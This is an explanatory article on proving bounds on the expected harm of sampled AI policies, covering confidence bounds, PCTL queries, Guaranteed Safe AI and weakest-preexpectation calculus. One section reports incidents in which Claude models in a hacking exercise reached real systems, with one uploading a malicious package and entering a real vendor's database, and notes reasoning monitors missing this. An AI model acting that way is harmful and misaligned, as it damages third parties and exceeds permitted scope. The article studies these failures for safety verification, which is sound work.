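# Proving bounds on the expected harm of stochastic AI policies

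## Sampled policies, expected harm and three kinds of guarantee

A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action a system could take next, and the system then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Chatbots built on language models work this way, as do many robots and software agents. The same request can therefore turn out well on one run and badly on another, so a guarantee about the system's behavior usually takes the form "the expected harm is at most c" or "the probability of a harmful action is at most δ". Computer scientists have been proving statements of this kind about randomized programs since around 1980. Attempts to do the same for AI systems are much more recent. Two early obstacles are the size of the systems and the difficulty of defining harm.

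### How a response comes to be random

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Each such computation is called a forward pass. In principle it is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same probabilities.

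Chance enters afterwards, through a loop that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. Each pass computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token according to them, and appends it to the text. The loop stops when it draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. If "all" comes first with probability 0.44 and "the" follows it with probability 0.9, the response begins "all the" with probability 0.396.

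The multiplication is easy, but the number of possible responses is a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different sequences of twenty tokens. A harmful answer can usually be worded in a great many ways, so the probability of harm is a sum over more terms than anyone could list. Each step of the listing also requires a forward pass. *BEAVER* (2025), a method for verifying language models, uses the number of forward passes as its main measure of computation because that number does not depend on the hardware.

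Whoever deploys a model can also change the probabilities before a token is drawn. The usual control is the temperature, a number T by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and as T approaches 0 the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable ones up to a chosen total probability, such as 0.9. In a humorous example from the University of Washington's lecture slides *Large Language Models*, greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", nucleus sampling with "known for its stunning architecture", and sampling from the unaltered probabilities with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

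These settings matter for safety because each one produces a different policy from the same model. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt and found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examined a small model that turns the description of a machine part into a list of manufacturing steps. One version got every test case right, yet over 9% of its probability lay on plans that greedy decoding never selects. Some of those plans may be good, but the test score doesn't show whether they are.

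An agent runs the same loop, with actions in the outside world added. The model produces text that the surrounding software interprets as an action, such as a web search, a command or an email. The software carries out the action and appends the result to the text, and the next forward pass starts from there. Here, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action or token, from which the system samples one. For a chatbot, the policy is the model together with its decoding settings. An agent's tools, and the people it reaches through them, are not part of its policy, although they considerably affect the harm.

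### Scoring harm

Suppose an office agent must clear old messages out of a mailbox, and suppose (unrealistically) that this can end in only three ways. A harm score assigns a non-negative number to each outcome. The table shows two harm scores.

| Outcome | Probability | Hours of work lost | 1 if a needed message is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only old messages go | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Needed messages go, but a backup exists | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
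| Needed messages go for good | 0.02 | 10 | 1 |

The expectation of a score is its average over all the random choices, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the hours of work, this is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.28. For the last column, it is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, which is the probability that the agent deletes a needed message. The expectation equals the probability of an event whenever the score is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, because the sum then includes only the probabilities of outcomes where it happens.

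Because a probability is a special case of an expectation, a method for proving expectation bounds, meaning inequalities on the average value of a harm score, also covers "the probability of a harmful action is at most δ". McIver and Morgan's textbook *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* (2005) bases its whole method for reasoning about random programs on expectations and recovers probabilities as a special case. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) write every property they consider as an expected value, including the probability of ever reaching a given state, the probability of reaching it within a given number of steps, and the total cost accumulated on the way.

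An average does not show how losses are spread across runs. An agent that wasted 17 minutes on every run would also have an expected loss of 0.28 hours, and most offices would prefer it to the agent in the table. Whoever chooses the score decides how much worse a permanent loss is than a nuisance, and no later proof can correct that choice.

For language models the score is usually 0 or 1, assigned by an oracle, a fixed procedure that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow the oracle to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In one of their experiments it was a list of three software tools. It flagged a response that began by warning that breaking into networks is illegal and then named one of the tools. That verdict is debatable, and any number proved with this oracle is the probability of such verdicts, which reflects harm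 in the ordinary sense only as far as the list was well chosen.

### Markov chains and decision processes

Calculating expected harm from three outcomes with known probabilities requires no theory. In practice, we have a description of the individual steps and must work out the outcome probabilities from it. The simplest such description is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state.

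A robot vacuum cleaner starts in an upstairs hall. Each minute it is in the hall, it stays there with probability 0.5, returns to its dock and ends the run with probability 0.4, or moves onto the landing at the top of the stairs with probability 0.1. From the landing, it falls with probability q and otherwise returns to the dock. Let h be the probability that a run starting in the hall ends in a fall. If the robot is still in the hall after a minute, its probability of falling is still h, so h = 0.5h + 0.1q, which gives h = 0.2q. If q is 0.005, one run in a thousand ends in a fall on average.

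A Markov decision process adds a set of available actions to each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Suppose the robot on the landing can either turn round, which always gets it safely to the dock, or clean along the top step, which ends in a fall 5% of the time. The probability of a fall then depends on the robot's policy, which determines how often it takes each action. If it cleans the step on one visit in ten, then q = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the decision process becomes the Markov chain of the last paragraph. The most dangerous policy cleans the step every time and has h = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. No other policy has a higher h, including policies that nobody has inspected.

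The same procedure works on bigger models, with software doing the algebra. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, model a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. A die settles nearly everything; the players have a real decision only when it shows a basket and they may take any fruit they like. The full game has around 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. (In that literature a policy is often the thing the software searches for. With an AI system the policy usually exists already, and people want to know how bad it is.)

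Some choices have no probabilities. *Probabilistic Computations*, a textbook-style chapter on random programs, illustrates this with two bets. Someone who bets against a fair coin landing heads ten times in a row wins with probability 1 − 1/2^10, about 99.9%. In the second bet, a blindfolded stranger calls the result of each toss, and the bet is against ten correct calls in a row. The stranger may be guessing, or may have a confederate in the room, and without knowing which, the bettor can't calculate the probability of winning. Theorists call this nondeterminism, and the cautious way to handle it is to assume the most harmful choice. For an AI agent, it would be natural to treat the next message from a user this way, along with the contents of a web page written by somebody hostile.

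Language models also fit the definition of a Markov chain if the state is the entire text so far, as Spieker and colleagues define it. The probabilities of the next token then depend only on the present state, because that state contains the whole past. The drawback is that the chain has as many states as there are possible texts. For an agent, the state must also include whatever its tools can change, such as files, mailboxes and bank balances.

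### Three true statements about one robot

Return to the robot that cleans the top step on one visit in ten. Its true probability of falling is 0.001 per run, though outside an invented example nobody would know that. Suppose its makers run it 1,000 times in a test house and it never falls. They could then truthfully make all of these statements:

- If the model's movement probabilities are right, the probability of a fall is at most 0.01, whatever the robot does on the landing.
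- With 95% confidence, the probability of a fall is at most 0.003.
- The probability of a fall is about 0.001.

The figure of 0.01 is a sound bound: it holds with certainty, given its stated assumptions. It is ten times too high here because the calculation ignored the robot's actual policy, but a lucky run of tests cannot make it false. It can be wrong if an assumption is wrong, and even a small error in an assumption can matter a lot. In the board game, the winning probability of 0.6314 assumes a fair die. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face lie anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 and assumed the worst case for the players, the winning probability fell to 0.4315. They observe that this small change to the die matters far more than how the players play. The calculation must also be correct. Budde and colleagues recall that the usual stopping rule of value iteration, a standard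 algorithm for such problems, turned out to allow arbitrarily wrong answers, and researchers had to repair it.

The figure of 0.003 is a confidence bound, computed from samples by a method that may be wrong with a stated small probability. The method is due to Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934, and for a test without failures it takes two lines. If the true probability of failure is p, then n independent trials all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Pick a small α, say 0.05, and rule out every p so large that a clean record would have had a probability of α or less. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = α, so the upper bound is

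p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.00299. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, also gives the "rule of three", a shortcut engineers use when there are no failures, which puts the bound at roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A bound of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. If there were failures, the bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer equals α. For 12 failures in 1,600 trials, a rate of 0.0075, the bound is 0.0121. Nazeri and colleagues use α/2 instead of α because they want a lower limit as well as an upper one, which would give an upper bound of 0.0037 for the robot.

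Scholz points out that a statement like this involves two probabilities, which are easily confused. One is the probability that the robot falls on a future run, and the other is the probability that the method gives a false bound. Suppose the robot's true probability of falling were 0.005. About one in 150 batches of 1,000 runs would still pass without a fall, and makers who got such a batch would announce a bound of 0.003, which would be wrong, though they could not tell from their data. Raising the confidence level makes this error rarer but weakens the bound. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that later use resembles the test, so it does not cover a house with a steeper landing.

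The figure of 0.001 is an estimate, a number meant to be close to the true value but not guaranteed to be above or below it. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the obvious estimate is 0/1,000, or zero, which few people would want to vouch for. Scholz describes a common alternative, which is to assume that the next run would have failed and report 1/1,001. That estimate is almost exactly right here, but as an upper bound it would have a confidence level of only about 63%.

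Nazeri and colleagues compared all three kinds of number on a real language model. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and gave each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for a few dozen short answers. At temperature 1.0, with each token drawn from the ten most probable, plain sampling found nothing harmful, so the estimate was zero. The Clopper–Pearson upper confidence bound was 0.092. A directed search through possible responses proved that the probability of harm was at least 7.9 × 10^−10, eight orders of magnitude below the confidence bound. This lower bound is sound and rules out the estimate of zero, but it doesn't limit how high the probability of harm could be.

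Budde and colleagues call a sampling method "sound" if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, which is a weaker property than certainty. They found that many existing tools fail to meet even this standard, often because they rely on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples. The textbook interval based on that theorem behaves very badly after a test with no failures, the case that matters most here, because it has zero width and puts the probability of failure at exactly zero.

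### Where the proof methods come from

Proofs about average scores go back to Dexter Kozen, who in the late 1970s and early 1980s gave a mathematical meaning to programs that flip coins and developed a logic for reasoning about them. Ordinary program logic uses statements that are true or false at a given point in a program. Kozen replaced these with numbers, and a proof established the average value that a quantity would have when the program stopped. In *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020) regard most later techniques in the field as instances or extensions of this logic. Kozen's logic covered only random choice. In the 1990s, McIver and Morgan, with several colleagues, restored worst-case choice alongside it because no physical coin is perfectly fair, so nobody can meet a specification that demands a probability of exactly 0.5.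 With both kinds of choice, one can ask for a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and prove what follows for all such coins. Their calculus works backwards from the final score to the program's starting state.

Probabilistic model checking developed in parallel, also from the 1980s. An algorithm computes the probability that a Markov chain or Markov decision process satisfies a stated property, so nobody has to find a proof by hand. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys applications of PRISM, Storm and similar tools, including airbags, pacemakers and the Bluetooth protocol, for which the models had more than 10^10 states. The two traditions study much the same objects. For instance, *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) translates any program with random and worst-case choices into a possibly infinite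 Markov decision process.

In nearly all of these applications, someone could write down a description of the system. A protocol has a specification, and an airbag has components with failure rates. For a language model, a forward pass gives the exact probabilities for any given text, but no one has a usable formula for how they change from one text to the next. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs (2025)*, and later Spieker and colleagues, nonetheless applied model checkers to portions of what a language model can produce. How far that approach can go depends largely on how much of a policy and its surroundings one can replace with something small enough to reason about, while the result still applies to the system that people actually use.

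## Writing the guarantee as an inequality

Nobody could prove "the agent rarely deletes anything important" as it stands. The sentence leaves open what counts as important, who sends the requests, how long the agent runs and what else may happen to the mailbox in the meantime. Two engineers could settle these points differently and honestly arrive at bounds a thousand times apart for the same agent. For the office agent that clears out old messages, one set of answers might be:

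| Choice | Answer |
|---|---|
| Harm score | 1 if a needed message is gone for good at the end, otherwise 0 |
| Oracle | A script that compares the mailbox before and after, and treats a message as needed if it is under a year old or has a "keep" label |
| Requests | A random draw from the requests that staff sent last year |
| Unit | One episode, meaning one request and at most 50 actions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling at 0.9 |
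| Attacker | May place one email of up to 500 words in the mailbox beforehand |
| Environment | The delete command removes exactly the messages it names, and nobody else touches the mailbox |
| Bound | 0.001 |

Write x for the request, a for the attacker's email and H for the harm score. The guarantee is then

max over a of E_x [ Pr(H = 1 | x, a) ] ≤ 0.001.

The inner probability comes from the agent's own random choices, and E_x averages it over requests. The maximum is over the attacker's possible emails, so it gives the worst case. It is outside the average because this attacker writes the email without knowing the request. An attacker who knew the request could tailor the email to it, so the maximum would move inside the average, and the left-hand side would stay the same or increase.

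An agent that never deletes anything satisfies the inequality, even if it fails at its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), therefore uses a "safe success rate", the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. An agent can also violate the inequality through harm that would have happened anyway, for instance because the mail server failed. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests bounding the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

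### Which requests the bound covers

An average over requests doesn't show how the risk is distributed among them. If the average probability of harm is 10⁻⁴, the agent might fail once in 10,000 times on every request. It might also be safe on 99% of requests and fail 1% of the time on the rest, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Staff with ordinary requests would never notice the difference, but somebody who wants a failure will look for a request in the bad 1%. A hundred attempts with that request produce at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

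The other extreme is a bound for one fixed prompt, such as the request for Wi-Fi hacking software that Nazeri and colleagues studied. The bound doesn't cover even a paraphrase of that prompt. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* reports experiments in which replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym could change a model's behavior significantly.

For a chatbot, a bound that holds for every possible prompt, and so covers attackers as well as ordinary users, is often false and not just hard to prove. Most chatbots will repeat a sentence on request, and if the sentence contains a word on the oracle's forbidden list, the probability of "harm" is close to 1. A more promising target is a set of prompts that someone can describe exactly, such as all requests that name one folder and one date.

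Each sampling setting gives a different policy, so a bound for temperature 0.7 doesn't apply at 1.0. The bound also stops applying if the software starts generating five answers and showing the user one of them.

### Actions, episodes and deployments

Even if each action has only a 10⁻⁶ probability of being harmful, an agent whose users together trigger 10⁸ actions will take 10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 100 harmful ones in expectation. The actions need not be independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

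The probability of at least one harmful action is a different quantity, and it is at most the number of actions times the probability of harm for each. For an episode of 50 actions, this gives a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For the whole deployment it gives 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. To keep the probability of any harmful action in the deployment below 1%, the bound per action would have to be 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, establishing that bound through testing at 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ trials without a failure.

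Nor does the expected number show how the harm is distributed. If the actions fail independently, a deployment with no harmful action at all has a probability of about e^−100, which is practically zero. Now suppose instead that a software update has a one-in-a-million chance of making every action harmful. Each action still has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the expected number is still 100, but almost certainly nothing happens, and otherwise there are 100 million harmful actions. (Correlated errors of this kind cause much more trouble once a system has several safeguards.)

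A per-action bound also misses harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. An agent might copy a confidential file to a shared folder and later make the folder public, when each action is allowed on its own. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study in a narrow domain, but it is a good reason to state the guarantee for the whole episode, even if the proof goes through it action by action.

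### From expected damage to probability, and back

When the score is in dollars, people usually want to know about large losses as well as the average. Markov's inequality connects the two. Let X be the damage, which is never negative, and pick a threshold t. Replace X by a cruder score that is t whenever the damage is t or more, and 0 otherwise. The cruder score never exceeds X, so its expectation, t × Pr(X ≥ t), is at most E[X]. Dividing by t gives

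Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X] / t.

If the expected damage is at most 1 dollar, then by Markov's inequality the probability of damage of 10,000 dollars or more is at most 10⁻⁴. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because an agent that causes 10,000 dollars of damage with probability 10⁻⁴, and none otherwise, reaches this one exactly. The inequality also applies to how the probability of harm varies across requests. If the average probability of harm is 10⁻⁴, at most 1% of requests can have a probability of harm of 1% or more.

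All of this depends on the score being non-negative. If the score subtracted the value of the agent's work from the damage, gains on most runs could offset large losses on a few. For example, an agent that earns 100 dollars on 99% of runs and loses 9,900 dollars on the other 1% has an expected net loss of zero.

Conversely, deriving a bound on expected damage from a bound on its probability requires the extra assumption that the damage can never exceed some amount M. If the probability of any damage is at most δ, the expected damage is then at most δM. For δ = 10⁻⁴ and M = 10,000 dollars, that is 1 dollar again. If the same agent has access to an account with 50 million dollars, the limit becomes 5,000 dollars, although the probability bound hasn't changed.

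Without a cap M on the damage, the expected damage can be infinite even if failures are rare. Suppose something goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, and the damage is then 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible amount adds 10⁻⁴ dollars to the expected damage, and there are infinitely many amounts, so the sum is infinite. Real accounts are finite, but someone still has to supply M, and a bank's spending limit is a far better source for it than a guess about what the agent would do. If the oracle ignores losses below some threshold t, the bound becomes t + δM to account for them.

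### The same property as a query

Model checkers accept their questions in a formal language, and the usual one for random systems is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. A formula combines labels on states, operators for time and thresholds for probabilities. If the label *lost* marks every state in which a needed message is gone for good, the guarantee for the mailbox reads

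P≤0.001 [ F lost ].

F means "eventually", so the formula requires that the probability of ever reaching a *lost* state is at most 0.001. This is equivalent to P≥0.999 [ G ¬lost ], where G means "always", because every run either reaches a *lost* state or never does. Replacing F with F≤50 would restrict the requirement to the first 50 steps.

The rest of the table goes into the model. The draw of a request becomes a random step near the beginning, and the attacker's email becomes a worst-case choice. When a model contains worst-case choices, the formula is true only if the threshold holds for every way of making them. The attacker knows the request only if the draw comes before the choice of email.

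PCTL can also express properties that a single inequality cannot. For example,

P≥1 [ G ( stop ⇒ P≥0.99 [ F≤2 halted ] ) ]

requires that whenever a user has told the agent to stop, it halts within two steps with probability at least 0.99. Expected dollars need an additional operator for costs, which both PRISM and Storm provide.

The logic cannot determine whether a text is harmful, so the labels must come from outside. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, the user supplies a function that assigns a whole number to each text, such as a count of male and female terms, and the query is about that number.

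Writing the formula correctly is a separate difficulty, and language models have not done it reliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong translation is dangerous because the checker can correctly prove a formula that doesn't mean what was intended.

### A false assumption about the environment

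If a hacking exercise runs on an isolated network, with no route to a real company, the probability that an AI model breaks into that company is zero for every policy, prompt and temperature. This proof no longer applies if there is a route, as there was in four incidents covered by an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026.

In each exercise, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which fifteen systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company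 was part of the exercise and attacked it.

Anthropic believes that isolating the network would have prevented all four incidents, but it also faults the models. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. The later assessment found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the surroundings look more real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A bound that relies on a policy behaving differently in a simulation and in the real world would therefore have needed a proof that the policy does so.

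The incidents also show that a low average rate of harm can hide a high rate in particular situations. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven runs of this severity, or about 1.5 in 100 million. In a later test that recreated the misconfigured exercise, with the only solution outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what such recreations predict, but the two rates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

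Checking the assumption while the system runs is a sensible precaution, but the source of the evidence matters here too. Anthropic found that one set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. Trying to reach an outside address before the exercise began would have been a better test, because the result doesn't depend on the model's account of where it is.

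### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches to guarantees of this form, each with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, possibly as a PCTL formula. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the mailbox example, the world model covers the delete command, the requests and the attacker's email, and the specification consists of the score, the oracle and the number 0.001.

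They argue that tests alone cannot support strong guarantees. In their example, a car drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and one might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (If failures are independent, the confidence in that bound is only about 63%.) The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

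Since "guarantee" can mean many things, the paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to random variations on a template |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, at level 5 using the system's internal states as well |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
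| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. They consider level 9 enough for a formal proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow. Clopper–Pearson bounds don't fit neatly anywhere on the scale. They have a formula for finite samples, but the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of an unrepresentative sample drawn by chance, and they don't rule out any part of the input space.

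World models also have a scale. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect are near the bottom. Higher up are causal models that human experts have fully audited, followed by models formally proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. In the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a perfect safety proof over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, that is about 0.905. The failure probability could be as high as 9.5% even with a perfect proof, so most of the work in such a case should go into the model.

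The proposal also requires specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy them completely and gains nothing by optimizing further. This is meant to counter Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. An oracle that matches people's judgment on ordinary outputs may fail on the outputs of a system that has been optimizing against it.

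### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs would not crash the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

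Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Some harms are hard even to define. For example, a genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and it isn't obvious whether an oracle for misinformation should flag it.

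A commenter accepts part of this criticism as applied to an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which made stronger claims, but objects that Dickson treats the 2024 proposal as essentially the same. Dalrymple and colleagues offer much narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this requires no simulation of a body. The commenter is right about that example, but Dickson also quotes a broader aim from the same paper, to prove that the risk of harmful applications of a given sequence stays below a set bound.

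Dickson's argument shows that nobody can yet prove a useful bound on harm in the everyday sense for a system that acts freely among people, but it does not rule out proofs about a list. The reply shows that such proofs are a reasonable goal. However, a list of known pathogens leaves out new ones, which are a large part of what worries people about AI and biology.

They also differ on whether probabilities are useful here. Dickson finds a 1% chance of a dangerous pathogen much less interesting than a guarantee that there will be none, and at 1% that is surely right. But a sound bound of 10⁻¹² per order would be useful, because over a million orders it would limit the probability of even one dangerous product to one in a million. The proposal explicitly allows such bounds, but the world model would have to be at least that reliable.

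Hatfield-Dodds makes this last point the main one in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. With a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone must now show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair defense of writing assumptions down, since people can then test them, as with the isolated network, but it gives no reason to expect the assumptions to be true.

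Human behavior is probably the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating it as a worst-case choice from a set of possible behaviors. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense by a co-author of the proposal, asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. A set containing every possible behavior is certainly large enough, but it includes people doing the harm themselves on the AI system's advice, so the bound becomes 1. A useful bound needs a smaller set, and nobody has yet shown how to justify one for people talking with a persuasive chatbot.

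The largest public effort to put the proposal into practice has moved towards problems that are easier to specify. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

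In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team for specialized AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Ammann, who took over as director in 2026, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct, and it is due to end in late 2027.

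Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Someone can write down exactly which data a firewall should let through, so most of Dickson's objections don't apply. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, not because of any difficulty with specifications. Still, a proof about a firewall is a guarantee about a program that an AI system wrote, and it doesn't limit what else the system might do. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work closer to the original question, including an Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents.

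## Working out expected harm backwards through a program

A proof of the inequality for the mailbox agent must connect the expectation on the left-hand side to what the agent and its software do at each step. If those steps can be written as a program, McIver and Morgan's weakest preexpectation calculus makes the connection. It takes the program and a harm score and produces the expected harm as a function of the program's starting state. For a program without loops, this calculation is about as mechanical as differentiating a polynomial.

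### The rules

A state gives the current value of every variable, and a score f assigns a non-negative number to each state. We write wp(C, f) for the average value of f after the program C runs. This average depends on the starting state, so wp(C, f) is also a function of the state. The table shows how to find wp(C, f) for each construct of a small programming language.

| Program | wp(program, f) | In words |
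|---|---|---|
| x := e | f with e in place of x | Fill in the new value |
| C₁; C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) | Do the last part first, and use the result as the score for the part before it |
| if b {C₁} else {C₂} | wp(C₁, f) where b is true, wp(C₂, f) where it is false | Follow the branch the program will take |
| with probability p {C₁} else {C₂} | p × wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) × wp(C₂, f) | Average the branches by their probabilities |
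| choose {C₁} or {C₂} | the larger of wp(C₁, f) and wp(C₂, f) | Assume the more harmful branch |

Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2020) give a small example in *Aiming Low Is Harder*. A program adds 5 to b with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets b to 10, and the score is the final value of b. The assignment rule gives b + 5 for the first branch and 10 for the second, so the expected score is 0.8 × (b + 5) + 0.2 × 10 = 0.8b + 6. This formula holds for every starting value of b, so the expected score is 6 when b starts at 0 and 86 when b starts at 100.

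The odd name comes from Edsger Dijkstra's calculus for ordinary programs. The weakest precondition there is the largest set of starting states from which the program is certain to end with some condition true. If the score is 0 or 1 and the program makes no random choices, the two calculi agree. (McIver and Morgan also call the score f itself an "expectation", although it is not an average of anything. Hark and colleagues concede that this can mislead.)

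### Why the calculation runs backwards

The forward calculation, which may seem more natural, starts at the top of the program and keeps a list of the possible states and how likely each one is. The expected harm is then the average of the final scores, weighted by probability. Kozen proved in the 1980s that this always equals the result of the backward calculation.

However, each starting state needs its own forward list, and the list keeps distinctions that don't affect the score. In the mailbox, it would contain a separate entry for every combination of messages the agent might have deleted. The backward calculation starts with whether a needed message is gone at the end, which is all that the score depends on, and adds other details only when a line of the program makes them relevant.

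Going backwards also makes worst-case choices easy. When the calculation reaches such a choice, it has already found the expected harm of both branches, so it only has to compare two numbers. A forward calculation reaches the choice before finding the expected harm of either branch.

Ordinary program logic can push a condition backward or forward through a program, but expected scores cannot be pushed forward. Bøving and Matheja (2026), in *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, credit the proof of this to Jones and conclude that anyone who encodes a proof method for random programs has to justify it by reasoning backward.

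### An agent with a filter

An agent proposes a harmful tool call with probability 0.02. A filter inspects each call and misses a harmful one with probability 0.1. A later section discusses how one could justify these figures. In the program below, each line starting with `//` gives the expected harm from that point on. The annotations are easiest to follow from the bottom up.

```
// 0.002
with probability 0.02 { bad := 1 } else { bad := 0 };
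// 0.1 if bad = 1, otherwise 0
if bad = 1 {
    with probability 0.1 { harm := 1 } else { harm := 0 }
} else {
    harm := 0
}
// harm
```

The score at the end is the value of *harm*. In the branch for a harmful call, the random choice gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The other branch gives 0, so just before the "if" the expected harm is 0.1 when *bad* is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first line sets *bad* to 1 with probability 0.02, so the expected harm of the whole program is 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.002.

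Nobody will know the first figure exactly, but an upper limit on it is enough here. If the figure is q, and q is at most 0.02, the same steps give 0.1q, which is at most 0.002.

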